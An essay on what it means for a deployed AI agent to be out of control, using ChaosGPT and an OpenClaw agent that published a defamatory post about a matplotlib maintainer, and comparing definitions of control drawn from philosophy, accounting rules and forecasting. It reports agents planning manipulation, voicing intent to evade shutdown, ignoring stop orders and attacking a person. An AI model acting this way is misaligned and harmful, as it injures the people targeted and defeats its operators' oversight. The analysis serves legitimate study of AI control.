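# Abdication and loss of control: is a deliberately released AI agent that nobody steers out of control?

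## ChaosGPT and the question it raises

In April 2023, an anonymous programmer started ChaosGPT, an AI agent with instructions to destroy humanity. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses and carries out actions, such as searching the web, saving a file or posting a message. An agent's operator is the person or organization that starts it and holds its accounts, keys or hosting. ChaosGPT was a deliberately released agent because its operator gave it goals and let it act without approving its steps.

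The experiment did no known damage, but it matters because people can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it was out of control. Some use "control" to mean the steering a person actually does, while others use it to mean the ability to stop the agent if someone tried. The same disagreement arises over later agents that had money and much larger audiences, and over agents whose makers gave up the means of stopping them. It can also determine whether a forecasting platform resolves a question about AI as YES or NO.

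### How the agent worked

The operator built ChaosGPT by modifying Auto-GPT, an open-source program that had appeared less than a week earlier. Auto-GPT connects a language model to tools, and its user gives it a name, a role and a list of goals in plain English. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the operator gave ChaosGPT the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and ran it on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid interface for developers. Its five goals were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. It could browse the web, read and write files, run code and exchange messages with other GPT agents.

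A language model on its own answers a prompt and stops. Auto-GPT kept the model running with ordinary code that turned each answer into the next prompt. Futurism reproduced the first round from the operator's video. Under the label "thoughts", the model wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans, and under "reasoning", that it could then work out how to use them. Its "plan" was to run a Google search, write an article on the results, and develop strategies for including the weapons in its long-term planning. Under "criticism", it wrote that it would need help from other GPT systems. The program then ran the search, fed the results back to the model and prompted it for the next step. Anything that broke this cycle would stop the agent.

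The spring 2023 version of Auto-GPT normally paused before each action and waited for the user, who could type "y" to authorize one command, "y" with a number to authorize that many in a row, or "n" to quit, and could also write feedback to the model. Continuous mode removed the pause. The instructions called the mode "potentially dangerous" and warned that the program might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". ChaosGPT's operator openly switched it on anyway. *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (Inquirer Technology, 2023) describes a video that shows the words "Continuous mode: Enabled", followed by the warning.

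### What it did, and how it ended

The first search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union detonated in 1961. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), ChaosGPT then proposed tweeting about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. It also started a second agent to research weapons. The second agent replied that it focused only on peace. ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming, but this had no effect, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google.

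By the time Vice published, the visible result was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. Know Your Meme dates both to April 5, the day the video appeared. One was about the Tsar Bomba and ended "what would happen if I got my hands on one?" The other called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and promised to eliminate them.

A second video followed within about a week. In it, the model's output ranked the five goals by what its resources allowed and settled on manipulation, so the account began replying to people who had commented on its tweets. The plan included hiding its true intentions. One resulting tweet began "The masses are easily swayed" and carried hashtags for domination and control. Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* reported about 2,600 followers and fewer than a hundred likes per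 tweet. A little later, Harrison Dupré, in *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, put the number of followers at about 10,000 and guessed that most were there to watch.

It is unclear how the run ended. Neither Vice nor Futurism reported a shutdown, and Know Your Meme's chronology ends on April 9, when the account was trying to recruit internet personalities. The agent could operate only while someone kept the program running and paid OpenAI for the model's answers, so it must have stopped soon after its operator lost interest.

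It is also unclear how much control the operator had given up. Harrison Dupré presumed that the operator, not the agent, posted the second video. The press accounts do not establish whether the program ran without a break between the two videos or the operator restarted it. They also do not explain how the program's tweets reached Twitter, and a person may have helped post them. Still, in continuous mode nobody approved the individual steps, and none of the coverage describes anyone redirecting the agent.

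### Who could have stopped it

The operator could have stopped the agent by pressing Ctrl and C or turning off the computer. Auto-GPT's instructions gave the keystroke directly below the command for starting continuous mode, and AutoGPT's current user guide still gives it. Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student who tried the same software that year for The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, observed that the agent kept going until it finished its task, ran out of money for the model, or was told to stop. A couple of hours cost O'Dell less than 20 cents, so running out of money would have been a slow way to stop it. The continuous-mode warning frightened O'Dell, who ended the agent by deleting everything and restarting the computer.

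OpenAI could have stopped ChaosGPT without access to the operator's computer. The model ran on OpenAI's servers, and the program needed a key from a paid OpenAI account to use it, as its instructions warned. If OpenAI had revoked the key, the program would have failed the next time it called the model. To do this, OpenAI would have needed to identify the customer running ChaosGPT, which a public video might have made easier but did not guarantee.

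Twitter's power was narrower. It could have stopped the posts by suspending the account, and the posts were nearly everything ChaosGPT did that anyone but the operator could see. The program would have kept searching and writing files on the operator's computer.

ChaosGPT had no mechanism for resisting shutdown, though its output mentioned the possibility. In a self-criticism in the second video, it advised caution around "human authorities who might try to shut me down", and it later tweeted that humans were naive to think they could stop it. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes preliminary tests in which the Alignment Research Center, an outside evaluator, put early versions of GPT-4 into a similar loop and found them ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. ChaosGPT ran on an older model. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats it as "merely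 a warning", because it could not form long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. Agents of 2026 can do far more. The case studies in *Agents of Chaos* include destructive system-level actions and partial system takeover. People still run agents without approvals, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns developers against skipping permission checks outside isolated environments.

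### Was it out of control?

Nobody appears to have been correcting ChaosGPT while it ran, but at least two parties could have halted it. Whether it was out of control depends on whether control means actually correcting an agent or being able to halt it. Everyday usage doesn't settle this. People would say a car is out of control when its driver has fallen asleep, even though the brakes work, but they wouldn't say that of a central heating system its owner hasn't touched for months.

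*Abdication* is choosing not to steer an agent, whether or not one can still stop it. This definition leaves open whether a person who abdicates has lost control or is only declining to use it. ChaosGPT's operator abdicated by switching on continuous mode, but could still stop the agent. Some operators have gone further and destroyed their means of stopping an agent.

*Exercised control* is control defined as monitoring and correction that someone actually carries out. The test is whether somebody watched the agent, compared its actions with what they wanted, and changed something when the two differed. This resembles the control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) counts among the requirements for being in control. ChaosGPT's operator evidently did some watching, since the videos exist, but no report mentions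 an intervention. On this definition, the agent was out of control from the moment it started. Its destructive goals don't affect this, and an agent left alone to book restaurant tables would also be out of control.

A party has control of an agent in the sense of *capacity to stop* if the agent would halt when that party tried to stop it. The party never has to try, so an operator who does nothing can have this kind of control. The definition has to specify a party because ChaosGPT's operator could stop it, while a stranger reading its tweets could not. Chin and colleagues likewise observe that one group can have control in a situation where another has lost it. By this definition, ChaosGPT was under its operator's control for as long as it ran.

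### Why one word can decide a forecasting question

A disagreement like this has to be settled when it affects a forecasting question, because somebody has to declare an answer. In its simplest form, a forecasting question asks whether a stated event will happen by a stated date. People assign probabilities to the event or bet money on it, and receive their scores or winnings once the answer is declared. The *resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding whether the question ends as YES or NO, and the *resolver* is the person or panel that applies them.

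On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, questions are resolved by the site's administrators or, for some especially important questions, by a Resolution Council named in advance in the criteria. Besides resolving a question YES or NO, they can mark it Ambiguous when it remains uncertain what happened, or annul it when the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. Nobody gets a score on an ambiguous or annulled question. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, which explains why its administrators try to follow the written text even when the result disappoints people. If two careful readers interpret a question in different but equally reasonable ways, one of them will score badly through no fault of their own.

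This happens with words that look much simpler than "control". In January 2026 US special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and people who had bet on a US invasion expected to be paid. Polymarket, the betting site, ruled against them. Quartz reported that the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and the company held that a mission to capture one man did not qualify. Traders had wagered more than $10.5 million. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* described a similar dispute from the summer of 2025, in a market with $242 million in volume on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. Photographs of his outfit were public, but people disagreed about whether it counted as a suit. The market first resolved YES, and after nine days and several disputes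 the final answer was NO.

The same problem arises when less is at stake. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would be selling meat grown from cultured cells. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "regularly sells" and "restaurant" meant, and the bet went to an arbiter.

Suppose someone had asked at the start of 2023 whether an AI agent would operate outside human control that year, and the resolver had to decide based on ChaosGPT alone. The question resolves YES if its criteria define control as someone actually steering the agent, and NO if they define it as the operator's ability to halt the agent. If the criteria leave control undefined, the resolver must either choose a meaning after the fact or, under Metaculus's rules, consider annulling the question, because more evidence about ChaosGPT would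 not settle what the word means.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to define their terms, to say in advance how borderline cases resolve, and to apply a test that the guidelines credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant say definitively whether the criteria had been met? One of their examples of a question that does poorly on this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. "Out of control" has the same problem, because a clairvoyant who had seen all of ChaosGPT's run would still have to ask the question writer what the phrase meant.

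## Control as steering that someone actually does

Defining control as exercised control is appealing because a switch protects nobody if nobody is going to press it. The view also draws on cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation that Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s. Chin and colleagues build on that tradition, and their control loop resembles the test applied to ChaosGPT, but their framework only partly supports the view.

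### An ability or an activity

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then attain them reliably. They exclude anything that would happen even if nobody acted, so nobody is in control of the sunrise. They also exclude success by luck, remarking that "being in control is an active state" that requires "someone or something" to be acting.

In their vocabulary, an *entity* sets the goal and a *system* pursues it. Someone who wants an office kept at about 20°C is the entity, and the thermostat and boiler are the system. Being in control depends on four conditions. The entity must be able to keep setting goals and to replace those that fail or stop making sense. The system must run a control loop, repeatedly sensing its surroundings, deciding what to do, intervening, and sensing the result. It also needs *requisite variety*, the cyberneticist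 Ross Ashby's term for having enough responses to deal with whatever the surroundings produce. A boiler too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Finally, any part of the system with its own goals, such as an employee, must have goals that fit well enough with those of the whole system.

An ability is different from an active state. A sleeping pianist can play but isn't playing. Chin and colleagues treat control as an ability in some parts of their framework and as an active state in others, without choosing between the two.

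Their account of requisite variety supports treating control as an activity. They hold that control depends on what a system will do, not just on what it can do. A boiler that could heat the room but is set never to run at full power fails in a cold enough winter, just as a weak one would. By the same reasoning, an operator who could delete an agent but never will has no more control over it than an operator who can't.

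But the words "someone or something" imply that the framework doesn't require the operator to do the steering, as long as something is steering toward the operator's goals. The thermostat works through the night while the person who set it sleeps, and that person is still in control of the temperature. If the system's own activity is enough, an operator who sleeps while a dependable agent works is in control too.

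When an operator walks away, the agent's own loop keeps running, so it still reads its messages, picks a response and posts it. A second loop is supposed to run around that one, in which the operator watches the agent, decides whether it is behaving as intended, and intervenes if not. Chin and colleagues allow for this outer loop, since on their account a control loop can be directed at a system's own parts as well as at its surroundings. The operator's loop stops at the sensing step. The operator may be as capable as ever of deciding and intervening, but no longer has the observations needed to decide.

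The other conditions are affected differently. The operator's range of responses shrinks to nothing in practice, though not in principle. Goal-setting also lapses in practice, because the operator could give the agent new goals but doesn't. Alignment need not fail at all, since a well-behaved agent may keep behaving well after its operator leaves, although the operator has no way of noticing if that changes. Exercised control is therefore the control-loop condition alone, with the added requirement that a person close the loop.

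### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent with very little supervision publicly attacked a stranger, Scott Shambaugh. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers review the changes that outsiders propose, known as pull requests. A pull request dated February 10, from the account crabby-rathbun, offered a small gain in speed (copy preserved in Longterm Wiki, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it answered an issue labeled "Good first issue".

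The account belonged to an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, free software that had appeared about two weeks earlier. According to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, the kind of AI that OpenClaw popularized operates on standing instructions and runs without being summoned.

Shambaugh closed the pull request. Matplotlib required new code to have a human in the loop who could demonstrate an understanding of the changes, and Shambaugh had written up this task for beginners to learn from. On February 11 the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched the maintainer's contributions to construct a charge of hypocrisy and looked for personal information on the web. The post presented invented details as fact and blamed the rejection on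 insecurity and prejudice. A follow-up post listed "Fight back" among the lessons learned. The agent later apologized in the pull request discussion and on its blog, and continued submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh's first account appeared on February 12, when nobody had claimed the agent. A few days later, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. It had run for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, acting at regular intervals. It published the attack eight hours into that run.

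The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. In a statement that Shambaugh reprinted, the operator wrote that the agent had instructions to create and manage its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions, finding projects, proposing changes and responding to issues. The agent also kept a blog so that the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages.

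The operator's messages were five or ten words long. Some asked what code the agent had fixed, or whether the blog had any updates. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. By the operator's account, after the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only to "act more professional".

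An OpenClaw agent takes its personality from a plain-text file named SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, push back against bullying by humans or AI, champion free speech, and "Don't stand down". The only rule limiting the agent was not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". Nothing in the file directed the agent to attack its critics. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added or changed, so the agent may have written some of its own instructions. If it did, the operator had lost track of the agent's goals as well as its actions.

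The agent ran for six days after publishing the attack, and the operator has not explained why. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the account was inactive by February 20, when *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) linked to Shambaugh's fourth post. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reported the next day that the operator had deleted the virtual machine and the rented server the agent ran on. It is unclear whether Shambaugh's request prompted this, because the operator's statement already included a farewell to the agent.

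### How much steering there was

Most of what anyone knows about the supervision comes from the agent's anonymous operator, who has a reason to play down their part. Shambaugh gave 75 percent odds that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The long run of activity is good evidence that a program was doing the work. Shambaugh adds that the agent produced posts of about 1,000 words back to back, too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. Neither fact rules out a short message from the operator at the right moment. As Daniel Feenberg objected in a comment on Schneier's post, nobody can know that the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt.

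This matters more for exercised control than for other definitions. If the 20 percent possibility is true, somebody was steering the agent, so it was under control when it did the worst thing it is known to have done. The attack would then be a case of a person using a tool to harass someone. Whether the agent was under control could depend on one line in a log that the public has never seen and that the operator may have deleted with the machine.

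If the operator's account is accurate, the agent was out of control, in the exercised sense, when it published the attack. The operator had not read the post and routinely answered reports about pull requests by sending the decision back to the agent. What happened afterward is harder to classify. By the same account, the operator heard about the reaction, judged the behavior unprofessional and told the agent so, which completes one control loop. In a later comment that Shambaugh found confused, the agent also mentioned guidance to work things out with maintainers and stop wasting tokens on arguments, and it placed that guidance after the incident. The operator therefore made some correction, but it was late and slight, and the post stayed up even after the apology.

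The remaining silence is ambiguous too. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator saw the story spread and was too interested in the experiment to end it, which would mean the operator was watching and chose to do nothing. Chin and colleagues treat a decision to do nothing as a normal result of the loop, after which sensing resumes. That seems right for some cases, such as a driving instructor who sits beside a competent pupil and never touches the pedals, or the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's driver, who is content to let a car coast downhill. But if it applies here, whether the same six days count as control or loss of control depends on whether the operator was enjoying the spectacle or had stopped looking. ChaosGPT's operator, who made videos of the run, could also claim to have been in control because they were watching.

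The stricter reading of exercised control avoids this by requiring that somebody actually made a correction. It wrongly implies that a driving instructor who watches without needing to intervene isn't exercising control. However, it is easier to apply in practice, because outsiders can sometimes find evidence of a correction but almost never of silent approval.

### What "rogue" has to mean

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who founded a nonprofit that campaigns against the AI race, opened his March 2026 Fortune commentary, *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), with the incident and grouped it with two others. In one, an agent belonging to Summer Yue, an AI safety director at Meta, deleted her emails in bulk and ignored her instructions to stop. In the other, a Chinese agent reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger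 wrote that there had been three incidents in three weeks and called that a pattern. The timing is wrong, since the attack on Shambaugh was more than six weeks old by then, but grouping the three incidents together is the more interesting problem.

Krueger describes AI systems as "going rogue, disobeying instructions, and resisting shutdown". Yue's agent fits the part about disobedience. In the post that Willison (2026) quoted, she had told it to confirm before acting, couldn't stop it from her phone, and had to run to the computer. She was watching and trying to correct it, but for a while her corrections had no effect. In Rathbun's case, there is no report that the agent received an order to stop before the operator deleted its machine, or that it resisted. It also didn't clearly disobey, since it was following the instruction to push back, though on most readings it broke the rule against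 being obnoxious.

So the label fits Rathbun only if "rogue" means that an agent did something harmful that nobody had asked for, while nobody was correcting it. This definition treats control as steering that someone actually does, and adds the condition that the agent caused harm. If "rogue" instead means that an agent's operator can't stop it, the label doesn't fit Rathbun. Krueger's warning about unsupervised agents can still be right, but the Shambaugh case is much stronger evidence of negligent operators and badly chosen instructions than of agents escaping the people who run them.

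### Programs that nobody watches

The Rathbun case also shows why anyone would want this definition. The operator could have shut the agent down at any time, but that didn't help Shambaugh, who had to spend hours that same day writing a public defense. When unsupervised software hurts people, its owner's ability to switch it off seems more like a reason to blame the owner than a reassurance. In his first post, Shambaugh also faulted the lack of supervision, writing that errant behavior "is not being monitored and corrected".

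This definition is far too broad. Computers everywhere run scheduled programs that copy files at night, renew security certificates or delete old logs. Nobody watches most of them, and many have run for years without correction. If control exists only while someone exercises it, all of these programs are out of control. The comparison with Rathbun is reasonable, because its operator had set up the agent as scheduled jobs, with a language model deciding what to do each time one came due.

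Chin and colleagues can avoid this conclusion because they let the system's own activity count toward control. Someone who wants files copied every night, and has a program that reliably copies them, is in control of that goal while asleep. A defender of exercised control insists on a human in the loop, so they can't give this answer and need another one.

One repair is to set a maximum interval between checks. A backup program would then be under control if someone looked at it once a month. The right interval depends on how quickly things can go wrong. Suppose checks come every *T* hours, the operator needs *r* hours to react, and the agent needs *h* hours to do something irreversible. The operator can be sure of interrupting it only if *T* + *r* is less than *h*. Chin and colleagues give the example of a security guard who passes a door every three minutes. The door is unobserved for two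 and a half of them, which is long enough for a quick intruder. For a backup, *h* may be months. For an agent with a blog, *h* is the time needed to write and upload a post, probably a few minutes. An operator who inspected Rathbun every evening would have seen the attack only after it was published. Preventing it would have required checks so frequent that they amounted to approving every post.

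The interval therefore has to vary from agent to agent, and someone has to estimate *h* for software that people value mainly because it can do things its operator didn't foresee. A fixed interval, such as one check a day, would be easier to apply but arbitrary. An agent would count as out of control once 24 hours had passed without a check, even though nothing about it had changed, and as under control again once its operator looked at it. Even so, this repair keeps control a matter of fact about supervision, which the alternatives don't.

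A second repair is to call an unwatched program out of control only if somebody had a duty to watch it. Nobody has a duty to watch a nightly backup constantly, but a person who releases an agent to deal with strangers arguably owes them some supervision of it. In Rathbun's case, matplotlib had a written rule that it wanted a human who understood each change, but the rule covered code, not what the agent published on its own blog. In most cases no rule exists, so whoever classifies the agent must first decide what its operator owed to whom. People who agree on every fact about the supervision could then disagree about control because they disagree about ethics or law. The repair also has the strange result that an agent still running after its operator dies isn't out of control if nobody inherits the duty to watch it.

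Requiring harm is the simplest way to exclude harmless programs, and it fits the way journalists use the phrase, but it has the worst drawbacks. Rathbun would have been under control for the first eight hours of its run and out of control from the moment it published, although its supervision was the same before and after. ChaosGPT, which did no known damage, would never have been out of control. Chin and colleagues rightly separate loss of control from harm, since a broken thermostat has stopped controlling the temperature even if the weather is mild and nobody freezes. People can also disagree about whether something was harmful. Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual" in his first post, then reported in a second that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. Some Slashdot readers denied that it was an attack.

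A narrower fix is to apply the definition only to software that chooses its own actions. The author of a backup script decided in advance everything it would do, so most of the checking took place before it first ran. Rathbun's operator could not have checked the agent's response to the rejection in advance, because the agent composed it on the spot. Under this fix, the nightly backup no longer counts as out of control. The restaurant-booking agent still does, and a defender of exercised control probably has to accept that. "Out of control" would then describe how people supervise an agent, and would not imply that anything bad has happened or is about to.

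### Delegating and abdicating

Chin and colleagues say explicitly that being in control can't require active control of every component at all times. Their running example is a delivery company, which leaves the driving to its drivers. The company steers the deliveries by setting routes and schedules, offering bonuses, checking whether the parcels arrived, and making other arrangements when a road closes. If a driver steals a truck and its contents, the company has lost control of that delivery, even though the driver still controls the truck.

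Someone who delegates in this way can still exercise control, as long as they check the right thing. If a delivery company pays drivers a bonus for every barcode they scan at the correct address, a dishonest driver can scan a parcel and then keep it. Rathbun's operator had a similar weakness. Asking what code the agent had fixed would not show how it was treating people, and asking about the blog might have shown this only after a post was public.

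In other respects the arrangement looked like delegation. The agent had a defined job, kept a public record of its work, and told the operator about maintainers' comments. But the arrangement had no step where the operator's judgment would change what the agent did before it affected other people. It would have been delegation if the operator had let the agent fix bugs on its own but asked to see anything it wrote about a named person. Telling it to respond without asking was abdication, or what some official documents call passive loss of control. This distinction has little to do with how often the operator and the agent exchanged messages. An operator who reads one report a week and rewrites the agent's instructions when something looks wrong is still steering. Rathbun's operator seems to have been in regular contact with the agent and to have used that contact to decline to make decisions.

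## Control as the ability to stop the agent

MJ Rathbun's operator hardly steered the agent but could have shut it down at any time. If control means the ability to stop the agent, the operator was in control throughout, even while the agent was publishing its attack on Shambaugh. This definition has precedents, though it sounds generous to the operator. Some philosophers have argued that a person can control something without intervening, and accountants and securities regulators use definitions of control that don't require anyone to exercise it.

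### The driver who never touches the controls

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt asks what separates the things people do from movements that merely happen to their bodies. He answers that people guide their actions while they are happening. In the paper's best-known example, a car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver is content with its speed and direction and may never adjust either. Frankfurt held that the driver is still guiding the car, because the driver "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was "in a position to do so more or less effectively" (passage quoted in full in Di Nucci, *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, 2013).

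Being prepared to intervene and being in a position to intervene are separate conditions, and defining control as the ability to stop the agent keeps only the second. Suppose a driver with a working brake has decided to let the car go wherever it goes. The driver could intervene but isn't prepared to, so Frankfurt wouldn't say that they are guiding the car. An operator who has abdicated may be in the same situation. Frankfurt's account therefore supports the claim that unused control is still control, but not the claim that having the means to intervene is enough.

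The philosopher Al Mele objected even to Frankfurt's version, arguing that nobody can be satisfied with how a car is moving without some desire or intention about its movement, and that this attitude is plausibly one of the causes of the coasting. Di Nucci replies that Mele needs to show that the driver must have such an intention, but shows only that the driver could. Perhaps the driver just intends to get home, and would step in if something threatened that. This reply works for the driver but less well for a forgotten agent, whose operator may have no wider aim that would prompt them to step in.

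Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, defines control more plainly in terms of ability: A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. The controller doesn't have to be driving B now, but it does need a wide range of abilities, and an off switch provides only one of them. A train passenger who can pull the emergency brake can stop the train, but can't make it go faster or take another line. Few people would say that the passenger controls the train, but just as few would call it a runaway train while the brake works. The ability to stop an agent may therefore be enough to keep it from being out of control, but it isn't enough to put someone in control of it.

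### Unused power in company law

Companies often own other companies that they leave alone, so regulators have had to decide whether unused power counts as control. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *§ 240.12b–2 Definitions* (2024), usually known as Rule 12b-2, covers the registration statements and reports that American companies file. It defines control as possessing "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a person, which here includes a company. The power can come from voting shares, a contract or something else. The definition doesn't mention using the power.

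Accountants have a more explicit rule in the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), which determines when a parent company must include another company in its accounts. An investor has power over a company if its existing rights let it direct the activities that most affect the company's returns, "even if its rights to direct have yet to be exercised". Evidence that an investor has been giving directions helps to show that it has power but isn't conclusive. The rule makes sense because, if only exercised power counted, a parent could leave a subsidiary's debts out of its accounts by never giving it an order.

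In an example from the version that the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012) brought into EU law, one investor holds 40 percent of the votes and twelve others hold 5 percent each. An agreement lets the largest investor appoint and remove the managers and set their pay. That investor has power, and whether it has ever used the right, or is likely to, "shall not be considered" in deciding so. Accountants applying this rule ignore much of what Frankfurt meant by being prepared to intervene.

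Under IFRS 10, a right counts only if its holder has the practical ability to use it, however unlikely the holder is to do so. A right may not count if using it would trigger penalties or bring the holder no benefit, if the holder lacks the necessary information, if the law prohibits its use, or if no replacement managers are available.

The analogy with AI agents fails in one important respect, because both definitions concern the power to *direct* a company, which is much more than the power to shut it down. A lender may be entitled to seize a borrower's assets after a default, or to forbid activities that would make default more likely. IFRS 10 classes these as protective rights, and an investor who holds only protective rights doesn't control the company. OpenAI's ability to cut off ChaosGPT looks like a protective right, since OpenAI had not chosen the agent's goals and had no everyday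 role in its work. By analogy with the accounting standard, OpenAI didn't control ChaosGPT, but it did under the capacity-to-stop definition, at least if it could have found the right customer. The operator had control under either definition, because they could rewrite the goals as well as end the run.

Regulators can also combine the two ideas of control. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.4* (1939), a carrier controls a company if it has the right or power to direct the company's policies and business, or if it is "in fact exercising direction". By the same test, an AI agent would be out of control only when nobody was steering it and nobody could stop it.

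### The exact definition

Capacity to stop needs a more precise statement than "someone could turn it off":

**Party *P* can stop agent *A* at time *t* if, were *P* to try at *t*, *A* would halt within time *d*, at a cost of at most *c*, with probability at least *p*.**

This condition can also be written as an inequality. Let *F*(*P*, *t*, *d*, *c*) be the probability that *A* would halt within *d*, at a cost of no more than *c*, if *P* tried at *t*. Then *P* has the capacity to stop *A* whenever *F* ≥ *p*. Allowing more time or a higher cost can raise *F* but never lower it. Someone can therefore favor the conclusion that an agent is under control by choosing a long *d*, a high *c* and a low *p*, or favor the opposite conclusion by doing the reverse. Two people may disagree about whether an agent is under control only because they chose different values.

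*P* has to be a specific party, since ChaosGPT's operator could stop the agent and a stranger could not. The phrase "outside human control" doesn't specify who lacks control. If it means that no human anywhere could stop the agent, it is false of almost every agent that depends on a commercial supplier. If it means that the operator can't, it could be true just because the operator lost a password.

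Without a limit on *d*, nearly everyone counts as able to stop nearly everything. The agent that Clayton O'Dell tried would eventually have run out of money, so it would have halted even if O'Dell had merely shouted at the screen. The definition should therefore require that the agent halts *because* *P* tried to stop it, just as Chin and colleagues refuse to say that anyone controls the sunrise. It should also set a deadline. Summer Yue could stop the agent that was deleting her emails if *d* was the time it took to run to her computer, but not if *d* was a few seconds.

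The right deadline, like the interval between checks, depends on how quickly the agent could do harm. IFRS 10 addresses a similar problem in an example where shareholders can change a company's policies only at a meeting, and a special meeting takes at least 30 days to call. A majority shareholder already has power despite the wait. So does an investor whose contract to buy a majority of the shares completes in 25 days, because the present owners can't meet before then. If the contract completes in six months, the investor doesn't yet have power, because the present owners have time to change the policies first. Power therefore depends on whether the investor can act when a decision is due. Thirty days may be quick enough for a company that makes its important decisions at meetings, but it would be useless against an agent that can write and publish an attack in minutes.

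The cost limit *c* excludes methods that would work but that nobody could justify using. It should cover harm to other people as well as *P*'s own expenses, because some of the most drastic ways of stopping an AI would cost whoever ordered them very little while doing disastrous harm to everyone else.

The threshold *p* matters because no method of stopping an agent is certain to work. Keyboards break and support staff make mistakes, so if *p* were 100 percent, nobody would control any agent. If any chance above zero were enough, even a stranger would count as controlling the agent, because they have a tiny chance of guessing the operator's password. A sensible threshold lies in between and should be higher for agents that can do more damage.

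The time *t* is easier to set but also easy to forget. An operator may be able to stop the agent on Monday and lose that ability on Tuesday. Accountants have to reassess control whenever the relevant facts change, and a judgment about whether an agent is under control likewise needs to state the time it applies to.

"Halt" needs a definition too. Suspending ChaosGPT's Twitter account would have stopped its tweets without halting the agent. A hosting company might shut down one copy of an agent while another runs elsewhere, or stop a program that restarts itself an hour later. For an agent with several copies, halting would naturally mean that every copy stops and stays stopped until someone deliberately restarts it.

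### An invented example

Suppose an operator runs an agent on a rented server and holds the only key to it. With the key, the operator can stop the agent within an hour 99 percent of the time. If the operator loses the key and can't recover it, that figure falls to 0. If someone tells the hosting company about the agent, the company can stop it within a week 90 percent of the time, but never on the first day, because its staff have to check the complaint. Both methods are cheap, so cost doesn't affect the result. These figures are invented.

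| Who has to be able to stop it | Within | With probability of at least | While the operator has the key | After the operator loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1 hour | 95% | Yes | No |
| Operator | 1 hour | 99.5% | No | No |
| Hosting company | 1 hour | 90% | No | No |
| Hosting company | 1 week | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Hosting company | 1 week | 95% | No | No |
| At least one of the two | 1 week | 95% | Yes | No |

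Losing the key changes the verdict in only two of these rows. The agent behaves exactly as before, and might even be doing useful work. If control means that the operator can stop the agent within an hour, the agent went out of control when the operator lost the key. But if it means that the hosting company can stop the agent within a week, losing the key made no difference. Raising the threshold in this second definition from 90 to 95 percent would mean that the hosting company couldn't stop the agent even before the operator lost the key.

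While the operator still has the key, the operator and the hosting company could both try to stop the agent. If their failures were independent, both attempts would fail only 1 percent × 10 percent = 0.1 percent of the time, so the agent would halt within a week 99.9 percent of the time. But the failures might have a common cause. If the operator fails only when the agent has copied itself to another company's server, the hosting company would fail in those cases too, and the combined figure would stay at 99 percent.

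### Abilities that disappear when someone uses them

The definition depends mainly on the words "were *P* to try", and philosophers have found problems with similar wording elsewhere. In "Dispositions and Conditionals" (1994), C. B. Martin challenges a natural test for whether an electric wire is live, which is whether current would flow from it if a conductor touched it. He imagines a device, the electro-fink, that detects the touch and instantly changes the wire. If the device makes a dead wire live, the test wrongly counts the wire as live before it is touched, because current would flow on contact. The device can also be set to make a live wire go dead when touched, in which case the test wrongly counts the untouched wire as dead.

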